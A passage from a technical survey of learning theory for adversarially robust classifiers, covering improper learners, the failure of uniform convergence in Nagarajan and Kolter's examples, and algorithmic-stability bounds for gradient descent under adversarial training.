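3. For any weighting of this set, the pool contains a model with weighted error below 1/3. To see why, draw n₀ points according to the weights. By ordinary VC theory, some such draw has the property that every model in F that fits it has error below 1/3. The drawn points are perturbations of at most n₀ training inputs, and the pool has a model that is right on all perturbations of those inputs.
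4. Apply boosting, a standard method that repeatedly raises the weight of the points the current models get wrong and adds a model that does well under the new weights. It stops when at least 5/9 of the chosen models are right at every point, so their majority vote has zero empirical robust risk.
5. Thin out the vote. A random selection of order v₀* of the models keeps the majority right everywhere. Here v₀* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of models for which the inputs produce every pattern of answers.

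Each model in the final vote comes from n₀ examples, so s is of order v₀v₀*. The third step avoids the difficulty with v because it treats each perturbed input as an ordinary example, for which v₀ is the right measure of richness.

For a target robust risk τ, the required sample size is of order

(v₀v₀*/τ) log(v₀v₀*/τ) + (1/τ) log(1/δ)

The dual dimension v₀* is always below 2^(v₀+1), so the dependence on v₀ may be exponential. When v₀ = 10, for example, this bound allows v₀* to be as high as 2,047. For linear classifiers, v₀* is only proportional to v₀. If no model in F is perfect, a reduction to the realisable case gives a sample size that grows like 1/τ² up to logarithms. Improper learning therefore leaves both of the usual exponents unchanged, but it changes whether any finite sample is enough.

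In 2019 it was an open question whether the exponential factor is necessary. The lower bound in the same paper is proportional to a robust version of the VC dimension that never exceeds v₀. Montasser's thesis later develops a minimax optimal robust learner and a complexity measure to go with it.

The algorithm serves the proof but is impractical to run, because it calls a robust training procedure about n^v₀ times, which is 10⁴⁰ calls for n = 10,000 and v₀ = 10. In practice, it is a reason to consider ensembles, which are improper relative to the architecture of their members. The negative result also depends on a class constructed for that purpose. For linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack, v is at most d + 1, so minimising the empirical robust risk works. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any standard class of neural networks has a gap between proper and improper learning.

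### Uniform convergence over only the models that training returns

In the bit-string classes, proper rules fail along with uniform convergence. In other settings, gradient descent returns an accurate model, but uniform convergence cannot explain its accuracy. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) study this second failure for the ordinary, non-adversarial loss in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*.

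They first trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, with one example per gradient step, until 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two bounds of the kind described in the previous section grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data thus divided the test error by 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by about five. Those bounds shrink like 1/√n only if the norms stay fixed, and here the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

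A natural response is to look for a smaller class that describes the trained networks more closely. Nagarajan and Kolter take this to its limit:

1. Discard any fraction δ of the possible training sets.
2. Keep only the models that the algorithm returns on the remaining sets.
3. Take the largest |R(f) − R_n(f)| over all remaining models and all remaining sets.

No two-sided uniform bound that holds with probability 1 − δ can be smaller than this number, even if it is derived with full knowledge of the algorithm. They then give an example in which this number is close to 1 even though every remaining model has a test error close to 0.

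The example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is a Gaussian vector in D dimensions, with D much larger than n and variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. Training starts from weights w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase the margins. The weights on the signal part become 2nu, and those on the noise part become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

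The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to every margin. What the noise contributes depends on the data:

- On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise vector, which adds about 32. The margin is about 36.
- On a fresh example, the noise is nearly perpendicular to everything in the weights. Its contribution has mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 when D = 1,000n. The margin is about 4, give or take 1, and the test error is about 0.004%.
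- On a copy of the training set with every noise vector reversed, the noise adds −32. The margin is about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

A Gaussian vector and its reverse are equally likely, so the reversed set S′ has the same distribution as the training set S. Discarding a quarter of all sets therefore still leaves at least one S together with its S′. The model trained on that S has a risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on S′.

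The norm-based bound from earlier also fails here. The weight vector has length about 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so even with the full training margin of 36, twice the complexity is about 1.9 at every n.

The second example is a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units. The data lie in 1,000 dimensions on two concentric spheres, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.1. As n rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, test error fell roughly as 1/√n. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The new set again has the same distribution as the training set, but the network misclassified all of it. Unlike in the linear example, this misclassification was observed in an experiment rather than proved.

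These examples are consistent with a basic result of learning theory, that a class of ordinary classifiers is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, learnability requires success on every distribution, whereas the examples concern one algorithm on one distribution.

The deviation in this result is large only when the sample S′ overstates the error, which is harmless because a guarantee only needs an upper bound on R − R_n. For models with test error below p, this difference never exceeds p. Rademacher bounds cannot use this fact, because symmetrisation gives the same bound, 2 Rad_n(G), on both R − R_n and R_n − R, and here that bound must be about 1 or more. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same weakness, but their argument does not cover purely one-sided methods. They also leave open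 whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which is common in adversarial training.

### Two replies

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the class of returned models can fail and apply uniform convergence to a substitute. For any surrogate predictor g, the expected gap of f̂ splits into three expectations:

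E[R(f̂) − R_n(f̂)] = E[R(f̂) − R(g)] + E[R(g) − R_n(g)] + E[R_n(g) − R_n(f̂)]

The middle term is small if g comes from a class with a small uniform deviation. The other two terms measure how much g differs from f̂. A good surrogate g depends less on the training set than f̂ does but predicts almost as well.

Their example uses inputs of, say, 40 random bits, with a label that depends on whether at most half the bits are ones. The learner labels every input correctly except the opposites of training inputs, in which every bit is flipped. It mislabels these unless they are also in the training set. With n = 10,000 training inputs, the test error is at most 10,000/2⁴⁰, or about one in a hundred million. But the set of all the opposites, with correct labels, is as likely to be drawn as the training set, and the learner almost always gets all of it wrong.

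The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training input and redraws them at random for every prediction. It misclassifies a given opposite only if the redrawn bits match the original ones, which happens with probability about 2^(−k). Its expected test error equals that of the original learner. The resulting bound on the expected gap is 0.07 for k = 20 and 0.00005 for k = 30, so uniform convergence is informative again.

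A second example is linear regression with more features than observations. Here the surrogate is the predictor the same method would return if the labels had no noise. The uniform deviation over the surrogate's class vanishes under suitable conditions on the features. However, the surrogate's training error stays near the noise variance σ², while the original predictor fits its training labels exactly, so a separate argument is needed to account for the difference.

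This defence does not overturn the impossibility result. Uniform convergence explains why the surrogate generalizes, but a separate argument has to connect the surrogate to the trained model. Negrea and colleagues know exactly what the learner computes in both examples, but nobody knows this for a deep network.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, trace the failure on the two spheres to the network's lack of bias terms, the constants added to each unit. Without them, scaling the input of a ReLU network scales its output by the same factor: f(cx) = c f(x) for c > 0. The network therefore predicts the same label on both spheres along a given direction, so if it is right at a training point, it must be wrong at the matching point on the other sphere.

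A bias on the output makes a change possible. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network satisfies

f(cx) = c f(x) + (1 − c)b

where b depends on the size of the output bias and on the training set. Bachmann and colleagues used radii of 1 and 1.11. An inner training point has f(x) = 1, so at its partner on the outer sphere the output is 1.11 − 0.11b, which has the correct negative sign only if b is above 10.1. For outer training points the threshold is 9.1. Accuracy on the moved set therefore jumps from 0 to the share of outer points and then to 1 as b grows. With more data b approaches about 19.2, so the failure disappears once the sample is large enough. A larger output bias removes it without extra data, and a finite network with two hidden layers of width 1,000 showed the same jumps.

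They also tested a conjecture by Nagarajan and Kolter that a trained network is the sum of a simple part that generalises and a noisy part that makes uniform convergence fail. They split the infinitely wide network into the eigenfunctions of its kernel and kept only the component that contributed most. This component classified training and test data perfectly but still failed on the moved set at small sample sizes.

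Bachmann and colleagues conclude from this that the failure comes from data in which only the distance from the origin matters, and that it does not carry over directly to other datasets. Their argument is convincing for the spheres, but it does not apply to the linear example, which has no output bias to adjust and has noise in many directions.

### From ordinary loss to robust loss

The moved points, which Bachmann and colleagues call an adversarial set, are not adversarial examples under the robust loss. Moving a point to the other sphere changes its correct label, but the robust loss keeps the original label. Error on the moved points therefore does not directly measure robust risk.

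The linear example extends to the robust loss. A Euclidean attack of radius ε lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₂, and ‖w‖₂ is about 6√n, so at ε = 1/(6√n) the reduction is about 1. Margins on fresh data fall from about 4 to about 3, which gives a robust error of about 0.15% when D = 1,000n. Margins on the reversed set fall to about −29, so the uniform deviation of the robust loss over the returned models is still above 0.99. The single gradient step can even count as adversarial training, because at w = 0 no perturbation changes the loss and the attack may leave the inputs unchanged. However, the attack is weak, since its radius is a twelfth of the distance from a class centre to the midpoint between the classes, or 0.0017 at n = 10,000.

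No comparable result exists for adversarially trained image networks. Such a proof would need a second dataset that is as likely as the training set and on which the network fails. In the synthetic examples, this dataset comes from an exact symmetry of the data, such as reversing the sign of Gaussian noise. Photographs have no obvious symmetry that would work. For example, a mirrored photograph is about as likely as the original, but a good network usually classifies both correctly.

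A large uniform deviation would also be weaker evidence against uniform convergence for many of these networks, because their robust gaps are large. The early CIFAR-10 network has a robust gap of 49 points, so any valid uniform bound over a class that contains it must be at least 0.49 on that sample. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument would matter more for recent models with gaps of about three points, where a bound near 1 would be far larger than the gap.

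## How does stability analysis avoid the worst case over a class?

Stability analysis uses how much the returned model f̂ changes when one training example changes, whereas uniform convergence doesn't take into account how training picks its model. If this change is always small, then on average the loss of f̂ on the training examples must be close to its loss on new ones. Versions of this argument date from the 1970s, and Bousquet and Elisseeff gave it its standard form in 2002.

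### Swapping a training example with a fresh one

Take a training set S and replace its i-th example zᵢ with another example z′ᵢ. Write g_S(z) for the loss at z of the model trained on S, and gᵢ(z) for the loss at z of the model trained on the altered set. The loss may be the ordinary or the robust one. An algorithm has uniform stability β if

|g_S(z) − gᵢ(z)| ≤ β

for every training set, position, replacement and test point z. For algorithms that make random choices, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, require this only on average over those choices.

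Uniform argument stability instead limits how far the weights can move. If the weights move by at most a, and the loss has Lipschitz constant L in the weights, the loss changes by at most La. The robust loss has the same Lipschitz constant, because a maximum of L-Lipschitz functions is also L-Lipschitz.

If z′ᵢ is a fresh draw from the distribution, the expected gap is at most β:

1. The expected training loss is the average of E[g_S(zᵢ)] over the n positions.
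2. The model trained on the altered set has never seen zᵢ, so zᵢ is a fresh test point for it. Hence E[gᵢ(zᵢ)] = E[R(f̂)].
3. Subtracting gives E[R(f̂) − R_n(f̂)] = (1/n) Σ E[gᵢ(zᵢ) − g_S(zᵢ)], and no term of the average exceeds β.

The stability proof does not take a maximum over models, so a network that memorises its training pictures affects the proof only if the algorithm returns it. An algorithm that returns such a network has β = 1 for the 0–1 loss, because removing a picture from the training set can change the prediction on that picture from right to wrong.

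β is still a worst case, but over datasets and test points. On-average stability replaces these maxima with averages over the data distribution. Because the third step is an equality, the average change in loss at the swapped example is exactly the expected gap. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, use this version for the robust loss.

The difference matters in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, where the uniform deviation is close to 1. Replacing a training example lowers that example's margin from about 36 to about 4, which is almost always still enough to classify it correctly, so the expected gap is tiny. But uniform stability fails because Gaussian noise is unbounded. Some replacement has a noise vector long enough to reverse the prediction at a given test point, so β = 1.

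### An algorithm that ignores its data

An algorithm that returns the same model for every training set has β = 0, so its expected gap is zero. On any one sample, its training error still differs from its true error by about σ/√n, the sampling error of a fixed model. The positive and negative differences cancel only when averaged over many samples.

So a stability bound of 1/n on the expected gap does not contradict a 1/√n lower limit on the realised gap, and it is misleading to compare the stability bound with a uniform bound that holds with 95% confidence. Even in expectation, uniform convergence usually can't use this cancellation, because it takes the maximum over models before averaging over samples, and for each sample the maximum selects the model whose error that sample most underestimates.

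An algorithm that always returns the "cat" classifier is of this kind, so stability alone does not guarantee a small excess risk.

### Two runs of gradient descent

Hardt and colleagues bounded β for stochastic gradient descent in standard training. Each step picks one training example at random and moves the weights by η times the gradient of its loss. Run the algorithm twice, on S and on the altered set, with the same starting weights and the same sequence of positions. The runs can separate only as follows:

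- With probability 1/n, a step picks the replaced example. The two gradients may then differ completely, but each has length at most L, so the distance between the weights grows by at most 2ηL.
- Otherwise, both runs use the same example. If its loss is convex and has smoothness constant H_w in the weights, and if η ≤ 2/H_w, the distance does not grow.

For the one-dimensional loss H_w w²/2, a shared step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηH_w, which lies between −1 and 1 when η ≤ 2/H_w. In general, let u be the difference between the two weight vectors and v the difference between their gradients. Convexity and smoothness imply ⟨u, v⟩ ≥ ‖v‖²/H_w, so

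‖u − ηv‖² = ‖u‖² − 2η⟨u, v⟩ + η²‖v‖² ≤ ‖u‖² − η(2/H_w − η)‖v‖² ≤ ‖u‖²

The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηL/n per step and is at most 2ηLT/n after T steps. Multiplying by L gives

β ≤ 2L²ηT/n

The bound does not explicitly include the dimension or the number of weights, though L may depend on them. With L = 1, η = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.02 after 1,000 steps but 2 after ten passes through the data, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound shrinks like 1/n if ηT stays fixed and like 1/√n if ηT grows like √n. If T grows in proportion to n at a fixed step size, the bound does not shrink.

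Strong convexity removes the dependence on the number of steps T. If the loss curves upwards by at least λ in every direction, a shared step with η ≤ 1/H_w multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηλ, so earlier separations shrink. This gives β ≤ 2L²/(λn). An ℓ₂ penalty on the weights makes a convex loss strongly convex, but a large penalty also raises the training error.

The argument for shared steps requires smoothness, which the robust loss generally lacks.

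### A stable rule without uniform convergence

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, who proposed on-average stability in 2010, studied problems that stable rules can learn even though uniform convergence fails. No such problems exist in ordinary binary classification, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) lists constructions for other problems, including estimating a mean from incomplete data. A simple version of that problem shows why gradient descent can succeed.

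Let v be an unknown vector with infinitely many coordinates and length at most 1/2. Each observation reveals each coordinate of v with probability 1/2. The loss of a guess w is half the sum of its squared errors on the revealed coordinates, and F contains every w of length at most 1.

For any n, some coordinates stay hidden in all n observations. Adding 1/2 to v in one such coordinate gives a guess that fits the sample perfectly but has risk 1/16. The uniform deviation is therefore at least 1/16 at every sample size, and a rule that may return any minimiser of the training loss can fail.

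Gradient descent from w = 0 avoids this failure because the gradient is zero in any coordinate that no observation reveals. The loss is convex with H_w = 1. If every observed vector has length at most 1 and training keeps w within F, then L = 2 and β ≤ 8ηT/n, even in infinitely many dimensions. One pass over 10,000 observations with η = 0.001 gives a bound of 0.008. The expected risk is at most about 0.000003, since every coordinate of w moves steadily towards v whenever an observation reveals it.

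### Without convexity

For a neural network, a shared step can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to 1 + ηH_w. At ηH_w = 0.01, 10,000 steps can multiply it by up to about 10⁴³. Hardt and colleagues avoid this growth by keeping the step size at or below c/t at step t. They also rely on the two runs being identical until they first pick the replaced example.

The runs are still identical after t₀ steps with probability at least 1 − t₀/n. After that, shared steps can stretch the distance by a factor of at most about (T/t₀)^(H_w c). For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

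β ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(H_w(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(H_w c)

The best choice of t₀ makes the bound of order T^q/n, with q = H_w c/(H_w c + 1). If L, H_w and c are all 1, then q = 1/2 and the bound is about 2.8√T/n. For ten passes over 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.09. With a single pass, T = n and the rate is 1/√n again.

Hardt and colleagues show that several common training techniques reduce these bounds. Gradient clipping limits L, dropout reduces the effective L, and weight decay of strength μ replaces H_w with H_w − μ.

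The step-size condition severely limits how far the weights can move, because steps of size 1/t add up to only about 12 over 100,000 steps. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that practitioners rarely use such a schedule. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a ResNet-18 trained faster and performed better with steps proportional to 1/√t than with steps proportional to 1/t.

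They prove a bound of the same form, T^q/n, for steps of order 1/√t in certain networks where multiplying all weights by a factor multiplies the output by the cube of that factor. The sign of the output then depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Their proof tracks that direction, which can change in steps of order 1/t even when the weights themselves take larger steps. However, the proof assumes noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half the lowest achievable risk. This excludes networks that fit their noisy training labels, where an explanation of generalisation would be most useful. The result is also for standard training, not adversarial training.

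### What high probability costs

A user has only one training set and wants a bound on its realised gap. McDiarmid's inequality gives one directly. Replacing an example changes R(f̂) by at most β and R_n(f̂) by at most β + B/n, where B is again the largest possible loss. The gap therefore changes by at most 2β + B/n, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) − R_n(f̂) ≤ β + (2nβ + B) √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

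Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound, which has this form, shrinks like 1/√n if β is of order 1/n but does not shrink at all if β is of order 1/√n. The inequality allows for all n replacements moving the gap by 2β in the same direction, but the effects of replacing different examples partly cancel.

Later proofs use that cancellation. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduced the factor β√n to √(βB), and in 2019 they reduced it further to β, up to logarithmic factors. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed one of the logarithmic factors with a shorter proof. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, restates a result by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen that removes the remaining log n factor. The table evaluates all five bounds without their constants, for n = 10,000,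 B = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Order | β = 1/n | β = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | (β√n + B/√n) √log(1/δ) | 0.035 | 1.75 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | (√(βB) + B/√n) √log(1/δ) | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2019 | β log²n + β log n log(1/δ) + B√(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.029 | 1.14 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | β log n log(1/δ) + B√(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.020 | 0.29 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | β log(1/δ) + B√(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.018 | 0.047 |

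Every entry includes a sampling term of 0.017, which does not depend on β. Because of the constants, the oldest bound, the McDiarmid bound above, is still the tighter one at this sample size. It gives 0.037 and 2.5 for the two values of β. The newest bound has a factor of 33 in front of β in its published form, and converting it with Markov's inequality gives about 0.09 and 2.8. For β = 1/√n, the newest bound drops below 1 at about n = 76,000, whereas the oldest never does.

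Even an algorithm that ignores its data has the sampling term, so no proof can remove that term for all stable algorithms. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proves a lower bound of order β + B/√n. Dewasurendra shows that the factor log(1/δ) on β is also necessary, by constructing a learner whose inputs contain exponentially many coin-toss features, each +1 or −1. The learner gives weight to any feature that is +1 on about five eighths of the training examples, and replacing one example changes that weight by at most β. Such a feature lowers the training loss but is useless on new data, and among so many features one turns up just often enough to produce a gap of order β log(1/δ). This learner is artificial, so a particular optimiser may do better, but proving that requires more information than β and B.

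Bounds for adversarial training also differ between the average and the realised gap. He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, derive both kinds of bound from differential privacy, which limits how much one example can change the distribution of the trained weights. Their bound on the average gap is of order √(log n)/n, and their high-probability bound on the realised gap is of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants, these are 0.0003 and 0.01 at n = 10,000.

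The excess risk can shrink faster than the realised gap. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) prove a rate of about 1/n with high probability for stable algorithms under a Bernstein condition. When κ = 1, adding a stability term to the earlier heuristic argument for that condition gives an excess risk of order β log n + C/n, ignoring the dependence on δ.

Strong convexity can give both the small β and the Bernstein condition. Training must also nearly minimize the empirical risk, which rules out the algorithm that ignores its data.

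### Computing stability instead of deriving it

The bounds for gradient descent require L and H_w, and valid values for a deep network are usually too large to be useful. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) instead computes stability with formal verification. The method runs training with an interval in place of each weight. At every step, the intervals contain all weights that training could have reached if up to k examples had been different. Passing a test input through the final intervals gives a range for its loss, and the width of that range bounds the change in loss. The method does not require convexity or smoothness.

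Such a certificate concerns datasets near the observed one, whereas the swapping proof averages over all datasets. To connect them, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker multiply the stability of every possible dataset by e^(−ak), where k is the number of examples in which it differs from the observed one, and take the largest result, M. The logarithm of M changes by at most a when one example changes, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

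expected gap ≤ M · exp(a√(n log(1/δ)/2) + na²/8)

For a = 1/√n and 95% confidence, the exponential factor is about 3.9. The bound is about 3.9C/n if every dataset has stability at most C/n, and about 1.4C/√n if the stability can grow in proportion to k + 1.

The 95% here applies only to the estimate of the expected gap, not to the realised gap on the observed sample. The paper also sketches a bound for the realised gap. This bound multiplies the certified width by 1 + √(2n log(1/δ)), or about 246 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. That width must cover the models from every possible training set, so the bound is unlikely to be informative at this sample size.

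In experiments on toy data, MNIST, and classifiers built on ImageNet features or language-model embeddings, the certified bounds on the expected gap were orders of magnitude smaller than earlier bounds with valid guarantees. The certified bounds were looser for deeper networks because the intervals widen from layer to layer. On the toy data, the test point with the largest possible change in loss lay far from any real data, so uniform stability can greatly overstate the expected gap. These experiments used the ordinary loss. A certificate for adversarial training would also have to enclose the attack's output at every step.

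## What does the adversary do to the stability of training?

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states the stability bound as (2L²/n) Σ ηₜ, which becomes 2L²ηT/n for a constant step size η. This bound relies on a smooth loss, but the adversary generally introduces kinks, where the gradient of the loss jumps. At a kink, a step on the same example can push two nearby models apart.

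### A kink in one dimension

Take a model with one weight, f(x) = wx, and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−ywx)). Let the example be x = 0 with label y = 1, and let the adversary move x by up to ε. For any fixed perturbed input x′, the loss log(1 + e^(−wx′)) is a smooth function of w. The worst x′ is −ε when w is positive and ε when w is negative, so the robust loss is

log(1 + e^(ε|w|))

The slope of the adversarial loss jumps from −ε/2 to ε/2 at w = 0, because the worst perturbation switches from one end of the interval to the other.

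With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.1, one gradient step lowers a weight of w = 0.001 by ηε/2 = 0.005 and raises a weight of w = −0.001 by the same amount. The weights become −0.004 and 0.004, so the distance between the two models grows from 0.002 to 0.008. Without an attack, the gradient at x = 0 is zero and neither weight changes.

In one dimension this does little harm, because the next step takes the weights back to 0.001 and −0.001, and this effect alone can never push them more than ηε apart. With many weights, however, each step can meet a kink in a new direction, and the separations add up.

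### A term that does not shrink with n

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how fast they add up. The robust loss is convex in the weights if the ordinary loss is, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. As before, let u be the difference between the weights of the two runs and v the difference between their gradients on a shared example. Convexity still guarantees ⟨u, v⟩ ≥ 0, and each gradient has length at most L, so

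‖u − ηv‖² = ‖u‖² − 2η⟨u, v⟩ + η²‖v‖² ≤ ‖u‖² + 4η²L²

The squared distance grows by at most 4η²L² per step, so the distance after T shared steps is at most 2ηL√T. Steps on the replaced example add at most 4ηLT/n on average. Multiplying by L gives a bound on the expected gap:

β ≤ 2L²η√T + 4L²ηT/n

The second term is the ordinary one, up to a factor of two, but the first does not contain n. With a single pass (T = n) and the usual step size η = 1/√n, the first term is 2L² for every n, so the bound is useless. Smaller steps reduce this term, but training then needs more of them.

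For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the first term is slightly too pessimistic early in training. The two runs are identical until they first pick the replaced example, so Bassily and colleagues multiply the term by min{1, T/n} when they bound the average over the random choice of examples. The term therefore does shrink with n if T is fixed and n exceeds T. But adversarial training usually makes a hundred or more passes over the data, so T exceeds n and the factor is 1.

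*Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) analyzes losses between the two cases. It assumes that the change in the gradient is at most proportional to a power of the distance between the weights. A power of 1 means the loss is smooth, and a power of 0 allows the gradient to jump, as it does for the hinge loss.

No better proof can remove the √T term for all convex losses. Bassily and colleagues show this with a loss that is easy to rewrite as a robust loss. Let the ordinary loss be ⟨w, x⟩, which is linear in the weights, and let x = 0. The adversary may leave x alone or set any one coordinate to ε. The robust loss is then

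max{0, εw₁, εw₂, …}

One training set contains n copies of this example. The other contains n − 1 copies and one different example, whose loss falls very slightly as the weights rise. Both runs start at w = 0.

- In the first run, the attack gains nothing and leaves the input alone. The gradient is zero and the weights never move.
- In the second run, the odd example eventually makes every weight slightly positive. On the next ordinary example, the attack picks the largest weight, and the step lowers that weight by ηε to below zero. The following attack picks another weight, and so on.

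Every step is perpendicular to the ones before it, so after k steps the distance between the runs is about ηε√k. With η = 0.01 and ε = 1, an arbitrarily small difference in the data leads to a distance of about 0.5 after 2,500 steps.

The construction needs at least min{T, 1/η²} weights, and training must start exactly at the origin. Bassily and colleagues point out that it would fail from a random starting point, because the run would miss the kinks. One of their open problems is to find a lower bound that holds under random initialisation.

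*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) applies both results to the robust loss. Its upper bound is a direct extension, and its lower bound is of the same order. The lower bound uses an example whose ordinary loss is smooth and convex, so smoothness of the ordinary loss does not protect adversarial training from this instability.

### How the size of the attack enters

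A bound of order η√T is flawed for this purpose because it does not depend on ε. It stays the same even as ε shrinks to zero and adversarial training becomes ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues (2022) therefore look for a bound that depends on ε.

They assume that the ordinary loss has smoothness H_w in the weights and that its weight gradient changes by at most L_x times the distance the input moves. Two perturbations of the same input are at most 2ε apart. The gradients of the robust loss at two weight vectors therefore differ by at most

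H_w‖u‖ + 2L_xε

They call this property approximate smoothness. The first part is ordinary smoothness, and the second is the largest possible jump at a kink. If the loss is convex and η ≤ 1/H_w, a shared step increases the distance between the runs by at most 2ηL_xε. The bound on the expected gap becomes

β ≤ 2L L_x ε ηT + 2L²ηT/n

At ε = 0, this is the ordinary bound. The price is that the extra term now grows like T instead of √T.

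The two extra terms, 2L²η√T and 2L L_x ε ηT, are equal at T = (L/(L_xε))². If L and L_x are equal, this is 1/ε², or about 1,000 steps for ε = 8/255. With batches of 128 images, CIFAR-10 training passes this step count in its third epoch, and from then on the bound without ε is smaller.

The ratio of L to L_x matters here, and it depends on how the attack measures distance. Xiao and colleagues define L_x relative to the norm of the attack. For a linear loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is the perturbed input, so an ℓ∞ attack gives L_x = √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. With pixel values between 0 and 1, L can also reach √d, in which case the ratio is again 1. For a deep network, nobody knows either constant well enough to locate the crossing.

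The √T bound requires only a convex robust loss with bounded gradients, while the linear bound also requires a smooth ordinary loss and small steps.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order ηε√T + ηLT/n on the distance between the runs, for functions with the same approximate smoothness. This leaves a gap between √T and T. In the convex case, their own inequalities close it if we track the squared distance, as Bassily and colleagues do. Write s = 2L_xε. One of their lemmas states that ⟨u, v⟩ ≥ (‖v‖ − s)²/H_w whenever ‖v‖ exceeds s. For η ≤ 1/H_w, a shared step then increases the squared distance by at most

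η²[‖v‖² − 2(‖v‖ − s)²] ≤ 2η²s²

and if ‖v‖ is at most s, the increase is at most η²s². After T steps, the distance due to kinks is at most √2 · ηs√T, so

β ≤ 2√2 · L L_x ε η√T + 2L²ηT/n

This extra term contains the factor ε, grows more slowly, and matches the lower bound up to constants. The table compares the terms for L = L_x = 1, η = 0.01, ε = 8/255 and n = 50,000.

| Term in the bound on the gap | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 | T = 100,000 |
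|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinks, general convex loss: 2η√T | 0.20 | 0.63 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Kinks, approximate smoothness: 2ηεT | 0.063 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 63 |
| Kinks, both arguments combined: 2√2 ηε√T | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary term: 2ηT/n | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

For a robustly trained linear model, the extra term can thus be much smaller than either published form suggests. It is still larger than the ordinary term throughout the table, and more data would not reduce it.

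The improvement does not carry over to neural networks. Without convexity, a shared step can multiply the existing distance by 1 + ηH_w and also add 2ηL_xε, and the separations need not be perpendicular. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, Xiao and colleagues obtain a bound of order T^q(ε + 1/n), where q depends on H_w and the step size.

### Where the kinks are

Whether the extra term matters in a given run depends on how often training comes near a kink. Xing and colleagues study this question for linear regression. Under a Euclidean attack, the robust squared loss is (|⟨w, x⟩ − y| + ε‖w‖₂)². It has a kink at w = 0 and another wherever the model predicts the label exactly, because pushing the prediction up or down is then equally harmful. Under an ℓ∞ attack, ‖w‖₁ replaces ‖w‖₂, which adds a kink wherever any single weight crosses zero. Xing and colleagues therefore expect ℓ∞ training to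 be less stable.

Their remedy is to add a little Gaussian noise to the weights and the inputs before computing each attack, so that training rarely lands on a kink. Let P be the probability that a noisy step lands close enough to a kink to cause trouble. For linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, all with Gaussian inputs, the √T term shrinks from order η√T to order

(√P + 1/√n) · η√T

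with high probability over the data. The term now falls as n grows, provided P falls too. There is also a term of order PηT, so the noise has to make kinks very rare in long runs.

Their simulation has ten features, 1,000 examples, label noise of variance 4 and ε = 2. Training starts from w = 0 and runs for 500 epochs with η = 0.01. At each step they divide the change in the gradient by the change in the weights to estimate how abruptly the gradient varies. The 99.9th percentile of this ratio was 323 without noise and below 250 with it.

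This setting is unusually favourable to the method. The true weight vector has length 1, and moving away from w = 0 in the best direction changes the robust risk at a rate of 2ε E|y| − 2. Here E|y| is about 1.8, so the rate is about +5 and the robust risk has its minimum at w = 0. The attack is so strong that the best robust model ignores the input. Training starts at this minimum, which is also a kink. If ε were below about 0.56, the minimum would not be at w = 0, and training could move away from the kink. Xing and colleagues also report that noise narrows the gap for deep networks on CIFAR-10.

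### When the attack is inexact

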